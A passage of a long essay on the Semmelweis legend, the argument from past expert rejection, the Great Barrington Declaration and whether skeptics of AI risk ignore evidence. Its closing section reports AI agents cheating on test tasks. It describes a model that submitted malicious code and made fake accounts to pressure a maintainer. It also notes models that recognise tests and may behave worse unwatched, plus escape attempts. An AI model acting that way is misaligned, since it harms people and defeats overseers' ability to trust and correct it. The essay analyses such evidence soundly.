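Jadraque and Carter add that after Semmelweis left Vienna, neither Skoda nor Rokitansky mentioned him in lectures or publications, even when they discussed childbed fever. They infer from this striking silence that the two men had never really seen the value of his theory. But Skoda and Rokitansky both recommended him for Klein's chair in 1856, which they would probably not have done if they had lost interest in his work.

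### Illness and death

In July 1865 Semmelweis's colleagues at Pest saw him break down. According to *The Life of Ignác Semmelweis (1818-1865)* (1972), he began to read out the midwives' oath at a faculty meeting when he was supposed to vote. Three professors examined him, and he left for Vienna on 31 July with his wife, their infant child and friends. Sinclair writes that the next day Hebra took him to the asylum under a pretext and the staff kept him there. He died on 13 August.

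The best document is the autopsy report, which a Hungarian medical weekly printed that year. Scheuthauer's *Semmelweis Ignácz tanár holt testének vizsgálata* (Examination of the body of Professor Semmelweis) reports gangrene of the right middle finger that had opened its last joint, a large abscess under the muscles of the left chest that had broken through between the ribs, and smaller abscesses in the left kidney. Semmelweis therefore died of pyaemia, the condition he had found in Kolletschka and in the mothers.

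The report also describes shrunken folds at the front of the brain and a spinal cord whose rear columns had partly turned to a greyish pulp. Theodor Meynert examined the tissue under the microscope and found widespread degeneration.

Hungarian physicians later argued over which came first, the infection or the mental illness. Benedek (1970), in *The Illness and Death of Semmelweis*, summarises the view of three colleagues that Semmelweis had no mental disorder, only delirium caused by the infected finger. Benedek rejects this because Semmelweis's family and his colleague József Fleischer remembered forgetfulness and childish behaviour lasting much longer than a week. Semmelweis had already been forbidden to see patients before the crisis. Benedek dates the start of the insanity to early June at the latest, because a medical article Semmelweis published that month promised a continuation that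 never came. The friends who sent him to Vienna were physicians, and *Orvostörténeti közlemények 55-56* (1970) makes the good point that they would have recognised a fever.

The autopsy supports Benedek, because an infected finger does not shrink the brain or destroy the spinal cord in a few weeks. The exact diagnosis is less certain. Benedek favours progressive paralysis, now known to be a late effect of syphilis, but admits that nobody has proved it. Theodore Obenchain, whom Jadraque and Carter cite, argues for manic-depressive illness and sees no sign of it before about 1857.

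Many modern accounts add that the asylum's attendants killed him. Noakes and colleagues quote the claim that he was "in effect, beaten to death", and a suggestion that his family may have arranged it. Benedek also thinks the fatal infection came from brutal treatment in the asylum. The autopsy report describes open sores on the right elbow, the left arm, a knee and an ankle, but its Latin summary attributes the damage under the skin of the limbs to infection that had spread through the blood. It mentions no broken bones.

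The finger may well have been infected before he arrived. Sinclair writes that an asylum doctor soon noticed the wound, which probably came from one of his last operations. In *Semmelweis kórtörténetének nyomában* (1973) (On the trail of Semmelweis's case history), a Hungarian historian reports that the staff found the gangrene right after he was admitted, that he refused treatment for it, and that he tried to jump out of a window. The historian would not publish where the case history was kept, and another contributor called the account a "legend". A record did exist, since Schürer von Waldheim thanked the asylum's director in 1905 for a copy. But the staff had an obvious reason to write that the wound was old, since they had restrained him when he tried to leave. It is impossible to tell how much force they used or whether it hastened his death.

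There is little evidence that rejection caused any of this. Semmelweis's open letters suggest that rejection made him bitter and depressed, but it does not explain the damage to his brain and spinal cord. The timing is also wrong. Schürer von Waldheim describes Semmelweis's first years back in Pest, soon after he lost his post in Vienna, as cheerful. Semmelweis broke down fifteen years later, when he was a professor and opinion was moving in his favour.

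### The familiar story, statement by statement

| Statement | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine washing greatly reduced deaths in the First Clinic. | Supported | The fall lasted, and the First Clinic's excess over the Second disappeared. |
| His figures proved his theory of the disease. | False | They could not show that every case had one cause. |
| He was the first to say that doctors spread the fever. | False | Gordon had said so in 1795 and Holmes in 1843. |
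| The medical world ignored or laughed at him. | False | Skoda, Hebra and Rokitansky backed him, and Michaelis tried the washing. |
| Doctors rejected him because they could not face their guilt. | Doubtful | It is plausible for some, but hardly anyone left evidence of it. |
| Doctors refused to wash their hands. | False | Many accepted the washing without the theory, though Braun's clinic later went back to soap for several winters. |
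| Deaths returned to their old level once he had gone. | False | The First Clinic averaged 3.6 per cent from 1849 to 1858, and only 1854 came close to the old average. |
| His enemies drove him out of Vienna. | Doubtful | Klein ended his appointment, but he left just after winning a licence to teach. |
| Rejection drove him mad. | Doubtful | The autopsy found disease of the brain and spinal cord. |
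| Asylum attendants beat him to death. | Doubtful | They restrained him, but the infection may have been older. |
| He died of the kind of infection he had fought. | Supported | The autopsy found pyaemia. |
| Recognition came only after his death. | False | Hirsch and others praised his work in 1864. |

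## The Semmelweis reflex and the argument from past rejection

Much of the familiar story is false or doubtful, but people still use it to argue about claims unrelated to childbed fever. They reason that if experts were so wrong about Semmelweis, we need not worry much about what experts think of some other outsider. The argument owes much of its appeal to how doctors, novelists and journalists have told the story since his death.

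### The making of the legend

When Semmelweis died in 1865, the Hungarian daily papers printed a few words about him, and his widow changed her surname. The historian Benedek Varga, in *Egy mítosz születése* (The birth of a myth), credits much of his later fame to the Royal Medical Society of Budapest. A public health congress in 1885 had drawn thousands of people and left the society's leaders eager for international standing. According to Varga, they needed a Hungarian discovery comparable to those of Pasteur and Koch, and they chose Semmelweis.

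The society's memorial committee put up a tomb for Semmelweis, planned which Hungarian doctors would write about him in which foreign journals, and collected money around the world for a statue. The collection took about twenty years and let the society tell his story in London, Paris, Boston and Melbourne. More donors came from England than from anywhere else, with Lister at their head. At the unveiling in 1906, a speaker told the spirit of Semmelweis that the doctors of the whole civilised world were making amends for his sufferings.

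Varga infers the society's motive, because the minutes he read cover practical tasks and do not record why the members wanted a committee. Interest in Semmelweis also existed outside the Hungarian campaign, since Alfred Hegar had published a German biography in 1882. But the campaign explains how a claim about who made a medical discovery first became a story that people with no interest in obstetrics could follow.

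People who retold the story also added to it. Barron Lerner, in *Searching for Semmelweis*, describes an exhibition, co-curated by Varga, that traced some of the additions. Lister admired Semmelweis but said that Semmelweis had not influenced him. He is nonetheless supposed to have said that his work would have been in vain without Semmelweis. A review of Sinclair's biography, *Semmelweiss* (1910), stated that practically all the obstetricians of the Continent had regarded Semmelweis as "a heretical, if not a blasphemous" innovator. Képmás' *One semi-true and one false myth about Ignác Semmelweis* (2024) reports that the Hungarian authorities ordered hospitals to adopt his washing method in 1862, but by 1910 nobody seems to have thought this worth mentioning.

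Fiction went further. *Ignaz Semmelweis* (Schreiner, 2020) describes a 1934 play in which Semmelweis cuts himself with a contaminated scalpel and invites the audience to learn from his decay. A 1938 short film about him won an Oscar. In Morton Thompson's 1949 novel *The Cry and the Covenant*, he hands out leaflets in the street telling women to demand that their doctors wash. Lerner's father, an infectious disease specialist, had fought his own hospital over hygiene. He gave his teenage son the novel, partly for its lessons about fighting for what you think is right.

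The latest popular version is *I Told You So!* (2026) by Matt Kaplan, a science correspondent at The Economist. Kaplan began the book after researchers asked him during the Covid pandemic not to publish their ideas because they feared ridicule or their supervisors. In *The Greatest “I Told You So” Moments in History*, a summary of the book, he writes that Semmelweis was "forced into an insane asylum by his own peers". Hebra, the peer who took him there, had publicly announced Semmelweis's discovery.

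### The Semmelweis reflex

It is unclear who coined the phrase "Semmelweis reflex". The American writer Robert Anton Wilson used it in *The Game of Life*, a 1979 book with Timothy Leary, and defined it as mob behaviour in which "a discovery of important scientific fact is punished". Schreiner defines it as denying new results on principle.

On Wilson's definition, the reflex occurs only when the rejected claim is a fact. Anyone who accuses an opponent of it must therefore already know that the claim is true, and the accusation cannot be evidence for the claim. Schreiner's definition avoids this problem, but the accuser then needs evidence about why the opponent rejected the claim, which is often hard to get. Levy, Klein and the Paris editor all gave reasons for doubting Semmelweis, some good and some bad, but even the bad ones do not prove a reflex.

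### The argument in its strong form

The argument from past rejection is older than the phrase. In August 1861 a colleague named Louis Kugelmann consoled Semmelweis by writing that, with few exceptions, "the world crucified and banned its benefactors" (Schreiner's translation). People now use it like this:

1. Experts once rejected a true and important claim, that chlorine washing saves lives.
2. Experts now reject this other claim.
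3. So their rejection counts for nothing, or is even a sign that the claim is true.

The conclusion does not follow, because both premises can be true when the new claim is false. Semmelweis's own career is an example. Physicians who had doubted the washing also rejected his universal claim, which was false as he stated it. Anyone who had decided in 1861 to disregard obstetricians' rejections would have lost the best available reason to doubt that claim.

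Ernest Hook (2021), in *Scientific Dissent*, discusses several other eminent scientists whom a fellow author had presented as victims of unfair dismissal. The chemist Linus Pauling thought that huge doses of vitamin C could cure cancer, but trials at the Mayo Clinic found no benefit. In 1989 Martin Fleischmann announced nuclear fusion at ordinary temperatures, and nearly everyone who tried to repeat his experiment failed. Hook points out that scientists tested both men's claims before dismissing them.

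### The weak form, with numbers

A more careful version of the argument is only that experts' rejection of a claim is weaker evidence against it than people suppose. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim given new evidence, shows how much weaker that evidence is.

Suppose that researchers make 1,000 new claims, of which 50 are true, and that experts reject 90 per cent of the false claims and 40 per cent of the true ones.

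| | True claims | False claims | All claims | Share true (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 20 | 855 | 875 | 2.3 |
| Accepted | 30 | 95 | 125 | 24 |
| All | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5 |

In symbols:

P(true | rejected) = P(rejected | true) × P(true) / P(rejected) = 0.40 × 0.05 / 0.875 ≈ 0.023

A claim these experts have rejected is less than half as likely to be true as one nobody has judged, 2.3 per cent against 5. That holds despite their bad record of rejecting 20 people whose claims were true, enough to fill several books like Kaplan's.

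Rejection counts against a claim whenever experts reject false claims more often than true ones. If 5 per cent of claims were true and experts rejected 90 per cent of both true and false claims, a rejected claim would still have a 5 per cent chance of being true, so its rejection would be no evidence either way. Rejection would count in a claim's favour only if experts rejected true claims more often than false ones. The case of Semmelweis shows only that experts sometimes reject true claims.

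The weak form has some force. Someone who thought experts rejected only 5 per cent of true claims would give a rejected claim a 0.3 per cent chance of being true. Learning that the real rate was 40 per cent should raise that estimate to 2.3 per cent, about eight times as high. But one famous case provides very little evidence about the rate.

A defender could answer that the general rate is the wrong one for a claim like Semmelweis's, which accused the experts of killing patients. Suppose that experts reject 80 per cent of true claims of that kind and 90 per cent of false ones. A rejected claim then has a 4.5 per cent chance of being true, so the rejection hardly changes its probability. This is the best version of the argument, but it needs evidence that these particular experts judge these particular claims badly. Even with that evidence, it only removes the rejection as a reason to doubt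 the claim, and supporters still have to show that the claim is true.

In practice, experts seem to have some ability to tell good work from bad. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* describes research by the economists Card and DellaVigna on papers submitted to leading economics journals. Papers that reviewers liked were more likely to be among the most cited, and even among rejected papers, those with better reviews received more citations. Citations measure influence, not truth, so this is only indirect evidence about the rates in the table.

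### Why the remembered cases mislead

People who learn about rejected scientists from popular histories see a very unusual sample, because these books select scientists who turned out to be right. Books about people who were ridiculed for being wrong would not sell well. Kaplan's book, for example, is subtitled *Scientists Who Were Ridiculed, Exiled, and Imprisoned for Being Right*.

Suppose, in the invented example, that historians remember all 20 of the people whose true claims experts rejected, but only one in a hundred of the 855 whose rejected claims were false. A reader would then know of about 29 people and would find that 70 per cent of them had been right, although the figure for all 875 is 2.3 per cent.

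The same mistake is possible with real data. Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* reports a study in which Kyle Siler and colleagues followed 1,008 papers submitted to three leading journals. The journals accepted 62, and other journals later published 757 of the rest. The three journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers.

All 14 of the most cited papers had been rejected, but so had 757 of the 819 published papers, or 92 per cent. If the editors had chosen the 62 papers they accepted at random, there would still have been about a one in three chance that all 14 would be rejects. The result does suggest that the editors were poor at spotting the very best papers. But the papers they accepted received more citations on average than the ones they rejected, which can't be seen from the top 14 alone.

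Rejection is also too common to be evidence of genius. According to the University of Vermont's *New study reveals editorial trends top science journals*, editors at Science reject about 80 per cent of submissions before outside review.

Lists of vindicated outcasts also often exaggerate the rejection. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who linked a bacterium to stomach ulcers, are on most such lists. The surgeon David Gorski points out on Science-Based Medicine that they first reported the bacterium in 1983, and that by 1992 several studies had confirmed its role in ulcers and treatment was changing fast. Kary Mullis, who invented a method of copying DNA, is sometimes listed too, although he won a Nobel Prize for it. Hook discusses him because Mullis later wrongly denied that HIV causes AIDS. The way other scientists treated Mullis was no guide to which of his unusual ideas was right.

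### The Great Barrington Declaration

On 4 October 2020, before any Covid vaccine was generally available, Jay Bhattacharya, Martin Kulldorff and Sunetra Gupta issued the Great Barrington Declaration. They proposed to end general restrictions and let the virus spread among people at low risk until the population reached herd immunity, when too few people can still catch an infection for it to keep spreading. "Focused protection" would shield those at high risk. Many public health officials condemned the plan.

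Edward Livingston, a professor of surgery, called Bhattacharya "a modern day Semmelweis" in Sensible Medicine's *The Semmelweis Effect and The Great Barrington Declaration*. He retold Semmelweis's story, listed other scientists whom experts had resisted, and quoted officials' abuse, including Anthony Fauci's phrase "total nonsense". He then wrote that we now know the declaration's authors were correct and the experts very wrong.

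Livingston's argument depends on that last statement, but he offers almost no evidence for it. If he could show that the plan would have worked, he would not need the comparison with Semmelweis. In a footnote, he concedes that there are "innumerable" examples of people ostracised for worthless ideas, and he mentions the "liberation procedure", a discredited operation on the veins of people with multiple sclerosis. He does not explain how readers should tell whether the declaration belongs with those ideas or with Semmelweis's.

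In his reply, Gorski calls this kind of comparison the "Semmelweis gambit". He argues that experts reject most unorthodox ideas because the ideas are wrong, and that defenders of bad science pick out the few mavericks who were right. He also quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that people laughed at the Wright brothers but "also laughed at Bozo the Clown".

That is a good answer to the comparison, but it cannot show that the declaration was wrong, just as Livingston's list could not show that it was right. Gorski's complaint that two of the declaration's authors shared a platform with an anti-vaccine campaigner cannot show that it was wrong either. His arguments about the plan itself are much more useful. He objects that Livingston never mentions the declaration's central idea, herd immunity through infection. The plan needed that immunity to last, but immunity to coronaviruses fades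 and the viruses change, as people found when the Delta and Omicron variants infected those who had already had Covid.

In a passage Gorski quotes, Livingston says the more important issue is the damage lockdowns did to businesses and schools. Someone could think lockdowns did more harm than good and still think the plan for herd immunity would have failed, much as Braun could accept the washing and reject the theory. Comparing the authors to Semmelweis makes it easy to miss that these are separate claims, because it treats the authors as simply right or wrong.

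Defenders also made the comparison before anyone could know how things would turn out. Gorski notes that one of them likened Gupta to Semmelweis in November 2020, a month after the declaration. At that point, the two cases had only the experts' objections in common.

Livingston's practical advice is better than his comparison. He wants experts to give reasons that the public can follow instead of relying on their authority. An expert who simply calls a proposal nonsense has not done this, even if the expert is right.

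### What rejection can cost

People who invoke Semmelweis are right that rejecting a true claim can lead to deaths. *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* gives the example of John Snow, who concluded in 1854 that contaminated water was spreading cholera in London. He persuaded the local council to remove the handle of a suspect pump, but the epidemic was already declining, and the Board of Health saw "no reason to adopt this belief". This was the post hoc objection again, and it was a fair response to the pump-handle evidence. But the sanitary reformers, who blamed bad smells, had been building sewers that emptied raw sewage into the Thames. Snow died before his view gained acceptance in 1866.

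Gorski thinks the real Semmelweis reflex of the pandemic was the health authorities' long insistence that Covid spread in large droplets, which fall quickly, when it also spread in fine particles that hang in the air.

Hook thinks scientists do well to reject or ignore premature claims until further evidence arrives, because otherwise there would be too many to handle. Following the biologist Gunther Stent, he calls a claim premature if no simple series of logical steps connects it to what a field already accepts. The chemist Michael Polanyi accepted this even for his own work, and thought his colleagues had been right to reject one of his early theories, although it later proved correct.

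Levy's question about how a trace of matter could kill fits this definition well, so Hook's rule would have excused physicians for rejecting Semmelweis's theory. But the rule is much worse for deciding whether physicians should wash their hands. Polanyi lost some recognition while his colleagues waited for more evidence, but women would have died if physicians in a maternity clinic had waited.

### Enough evidence to act

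A person can have good reason to act on a claim without having good reason to believe it. A physician early in 1848 who gave the washing a 10 per cent chance of working, for example, could have had good reason to try it, but it would be odd to say that he believed in it.

Suppose that his clinic admits 3,500 women a year, about as many as the First Clinic did, and that the washing, if it works, cuts the death rate from 10 per cent to 2. It would then save 280 lives a year. His expected saving is the probability that it works multiplied by the number of lives it would save:

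0.10 × 280 = 28 lives a year

He has to weigh this against the drawbacks of washing. Chlorinated lime was cheap, but Képmás describes the washing as slow, tedious and hard on the skin, and Schreiner adds that many doctors thought it a waste of time. Sore hands and lost minutes matter far less than 28 deaths. Even if he thought these drawbacks were as bad as one death a year, he should wash if he thought the chance of it working was more than one in 280, or about 0.4 per cent.

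So the lack of proof in the figures could be a good reason not to believe Semmelweis but still a terrible reason not to wash. Bartsch, for example, doubted in 1849 that the washing worked but wanted it to continue.

Szocik and Loeb (2026), in *When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?*, use Kaplan's account of Semmelweis for a similar purpose. They argue that an unusual object from outside the solar system can deserve more telescope time even when there is little evidence that anyone built it. They caution that past cases "do not prove" anything about a present one. They also want researchers to say in advance which observations would distinguish the possible explanations, to consider the resources required, and to stop when a natural explanation is good enough. Kaplan similarly wants funding for strange ideas whose proponents have a good reason and a convincing plan for testing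 them.

One limit on acting on small probabilities is that there are too many of them. In the invented example, a rejected claim has a 2.3 per cent chance of being true, which would be enough to justify the washing on its own, with about six expected lives saved a year. But there are 875 rejected claims, and a clinic could not adopt a precaution for each of them and still have time to deliver babies. Precautions against Braun's thirty causes alone would have kept its staff busy. The clinic has to choose between claims, and the history of rejection cannot provide the evidence it needs about each one. Semmelweis had such evidence in the monthly deaths.

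The other limit is that a precaution can do harm. If the washing had saved 280 women a year when it worked but killed 40 a year when it did not, the same physician would have had to subtract those deaths:

0.10 × 280 − 0.90 × 40 = 28 − 36 = −8 lives a year

He should then have refused until he had better evidence. The biologist Peter Duesberg, another of Hook's examples, argued that drug use, not HIV, caused AIDS. The South African government followed his advice and saved money by withholding effective treatment and prevention. Hook cites an estimate that more than 300,000 people died unnecessarily as a result. In the dispute over the Great Barrington Declaration, both lifting the restrictions and keeping them could do great harm, so neither side could defend its policy as a precaution that would do little harm if it was wrong.

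## Whether skeptics of AI risk ignore evidence

Semmelweis's name now appears in writing about AI, as in Sahra Arslan's column *AI ve Semmelweis Refleksi* (AI and the Semmelweis reflex), which a Turkish news site published in September 2026. But the fullest case that skeptics of AI risk ignore evidence, Roman Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), relies mainly on other comparisons. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, writes that "a vocal group of skeptics is unwilling to accept this inconvenient truth", and likens them to people who deny climate change and to the tobacco companies that called cigarettes safe.

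Yampolskiy says some skeptics have never read the literature, some have met only weak versions of the arguments, and some depend on AI for their salaries and reputations. He does not think they are stupid or wicked. An AI researcher makes a similar complaint in a New Scientist article, *Facing AI extinction* (2023). The researcher had assumed that colleagues had good reasons not to worry about human extinction, but after ten years in the field decided that the main reasons were cultural and historical.

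Set out in full, the charge has four premises:

1. There is good evidence that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. Skeptics know this evidence or could easily find it.
3. They dismiss it.
4. They do so for reasons other than its quality.

Yampolskiy's explanations do not all fit together. A researcher who has never encountered the arguments for AI risk cannot be rejecting them to protect his salary, though he may have avoided them for that reason.

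### What skeptics answer

Many fears about advanced AI rest on instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to keep itself running and gather resources, because it could not reach the goal if it were switched off or lacked the means. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who puts the risk at about zero, answers that people's desire for control came from evolution and that engineers have no reason to build it into machines. In a post that Yampolskiy quotes, LeCun also considers whether such drives could appear by themselves. He thinks this would require engineers who were brilliant enough to build the system but left out obvious safeguards through carelessness.

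Yampolskiy objects that LeCun dismisses research that derives these drives from game theory and economics. LeCun may well be wrong, but he knows the argument and has given a reason for rejecting it.

Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, objects that every doom scenario depends on a long chain of events, any one of which might not happen. If a catastrophe took ten independent steps, each with a 70 per cent chance, its probability would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. This is a serious argument, but the steps are probably not independent, since an AI capable enough to complete one is more likely to complete the next. There may also be many chains that lead to catastrophe. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's 2023 survey, also called *AI Risk Skepticism*, responds only that AI is already harmful and becomes more dangerous as it grows more sophisticated, which does not address the probability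 calculation.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new methods slowly. They think this leaves time to keep AI under control by ordinary means.

Other skeptics direct the accusation at the people who warn of catastrophe. Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI executives to cigarette makers, who responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead talk about future disasters, so that documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and only the companies seem able to control what they have made. He points out that some executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 and that none of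 them kept to it.

Kayser-Bril, who writes for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, does not ignore evidence that AI does harm. He thinks the industry is drawing attention away from it. But his argument is about who benefits from talk of catastrophe, and that does not show the warnings are false, because a company can also profit from a true warning.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the Distraction Argument and find little support for it. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while people were talking about extinction. But they found no evidence that the talk caused the investment, and think it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT set off both. Even if the talk did bring in money, some of that money could go towards fixing present harms. (One of them works at the Future of Life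 Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, though the argument does not depend on that.)

Swoboda and colleagues also observe that skeptics have made their case mostly in interviews, blog posts and opinion pieces, and seldom in scholarly work. Someone who reads only the academic literature could therefore easily conclude that skeptics have no arguments.

### How good the evidence is

Yampolskiy calls the evidence for AI risk "overwhelming", but he reserves the word denialism for people who deny the risks of existing systems. He accepts the word skepticism for doubts about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a system that does not exist. Most of the feared catastrophes involve superintelligence.

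He thinks the strongest argument is that someone could build a dangerous AI on purpose. This is enough to show that AI could do serious harm, but not how much harm or how likely it is.

He also defines denial of AI risk as doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus. The consensus he describes is mainly among AI safety researchers, many of whom chose the field because they were already worried. Against the objection that most AI researchers are not worried, he argues that facts are not decided by vote. He is right, but then a consensus among safety researchers doesn't settle the question either.

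Researchers can now observe misbehaviour in real systems. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on their tasks in 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. The highest rates were 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

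The UK AI Security Institute described a more alarming case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). During a test that July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards, and it reports that no harm resulted.

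*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, lists some of the arguments skeptics use to discount such results: AIs have tried to escape only a small fraction of the time, only in contrived laboratory scenarios, and perhaps they were only playing a role. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that people have met the warning signs with "a collective shrug".

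These objections are about the quality of the evidence, though, and experiments can test them. When the institute reran its scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked no less often. This is some evidence that it wasn't playing a role, although it may not have believed what it was told. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may behave worse when they don't think they are.

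Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, accepts that AI does damage. He describes the harms he discusses as "side effects of reckless experiments" by companies chasing superintelligence, and thinks ordinary safety practices could prevent them. Gray Swan's figures give this view some support. One advanced model cheats in fewer than one run in a hundred while others cheat in more than half, so cheating is not an unavoidable property of capable AI.

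The same figures can worry someone who thinks even the best model cheats too often. At a rate of 0.8 per cent, a million runs would include 8,000 cases of cheating. Both sides can accept the measurements. They disagree about whether developers will be able to make misbehaviour rare in much more powerful systems or will only teach those systems to hide it, and cheating rates in today's models do not settle that question.

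There is good evidence that current AI systems sometimes deceive people and break rules, and that people could use AI to do great harm. The evidence that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe is indirect, because it depends on arguments about how later systems will differ from current ones. It is still evidence, so a skeptic who says there is none is wrong.

### What AI researchers have heard of

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked whether experts doubt the danger because they don't know the arguments. (P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a large machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning, and how much they agreed with nine statements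 about AI.

Many were unfamiliar with the safety terms. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. For scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, the figure was 58 per cent. (Field's abstract mistakenly reports that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence. In the results, that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

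People who knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in the answers. The relationship looks much stronger in another comparison. Among people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

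This comparison rests on very few people. The 15 per cent was three or four people in a group of roughly 20 to 25. Some of that group were probably AI safety researchers, who know the term and worry about AI because of their work. Every average score that Field prints for safety researchers is a multiple of one seventh, so there were probably seven of them, and their average on this statement is too low for any of them to have agreed with it. If all seven were in the group that knew the term, a little over a fifth of the others in that group agreed. That is still below 41 per cent, but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance.

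Even a strong correlation would not show that ignorance causes skepticism, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Knowing a term is also a poor measure of knowing the argument behind it. Only 21 per cent knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, but 51 per cent agreed that advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is much of what the term means.

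Field also ran a small experiment that could have shown cause and effect. Participants read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology or AI, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the data were too weak to show that the texts made a difference. With 87 people left at that stage, each text had only about 22 readers, and the reading took less than five minutes, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

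Field concludes that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The survey is consistent with that but is only weak evidence for it. It better supports the modest claim that many AI researchers have not studied the case for catastrophe. They could easily find the public literature, but most of them cannot be suppressing arguments they have never encountered.

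The survey also shows that researchers can doubt the danger without dismissing it. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120 per cent, so at least about a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both. Only 17 per cent thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. However, people interested in AI safety may have been more willing to answer, so actual concern among researchers could be lower.

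### Eighty hours of reading and argument

Yampolskiy thinks that a smart person who studies the best literature on AI risk can hardly remain unconvinced. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in 2024, describes something close to a test of this. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, and the other two were experts in the subject. The worried participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by the wider effective altruism community.

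For eight weeks the two groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. They tried to find questions about the near future whose answers would change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

Almost nobody changed sides. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments.

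The institute found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But one reader of the results noticed that the skeptics' summary of the worried group's arguments left out the point that group had put first, that survival requires many things to go right. The omission matters because that point is the reverse of Shermer's point about the chain of events. Even so, nobody could reasonably say that these skeptics had not looked at the evidence.

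The skeptics gave the case for AI risk less weight than the worried group did. They tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps, and they started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as happened when humans did. Neither starting point is absurd, and each side could accuse the other of choosing the comparison that suited it.

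The skeptics also saw risks in AI. They gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, compared with 40 per cent in the worried group. Many skeptics considered even their own small estimates for this century worryingly high.

The skeptics also said they would become more worried if evaluators found that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. People who had decided to ignore all evidence would not volunteer what would change their minds. The best check on their sincerity would be to show them the 2026 test results and ask for their estimates again.

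Opponents who work together often still disagree. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had done research with people who held rival theories. About 34 per cent described some change of belief, 24 per cent described none, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. The small change in belief in the AI study is therefore weak evidence that either side is unusually stubborn.

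The study included only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it cannot establish how most skeptics think. It does show that a person can study the case for catastrophe at length, describe it fairly and still find it weak.

Others dismiss the case for AI risk with much less study. *Big bang, low bar* criticises an editorial in the journal Nature that called the warnings "fearmongering narratives", although eminent computer scientists such as Stuart Russell had made them. It argues that Nature could not have had the expertise to be so certain. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* says that machine learning researchers seem to assume by default that everything will go well, and that nothing needs to change until there is overwhelming evidence otherwise. If this one observer's impression is accurate, some of them have never weighed the evidence.

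### Who underestimated AI

Skeptics have a worse record on the speed of AI progress. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July.

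Superforecasters and experts in an earlier tournament also badly underestimated AI progress. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the superforecasters gave a probability of only 9.7 per cent to AI test results that were later achieved. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 per cent by September.

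A forecast of what AI will be able to do is not a forecast of catastrophe. If a catastrophe from AI requires powerful AI, its probability is the product of two others:

P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(powerful AI by 2100) × P(catastrophe by 2100 | powerful AI by 2100)

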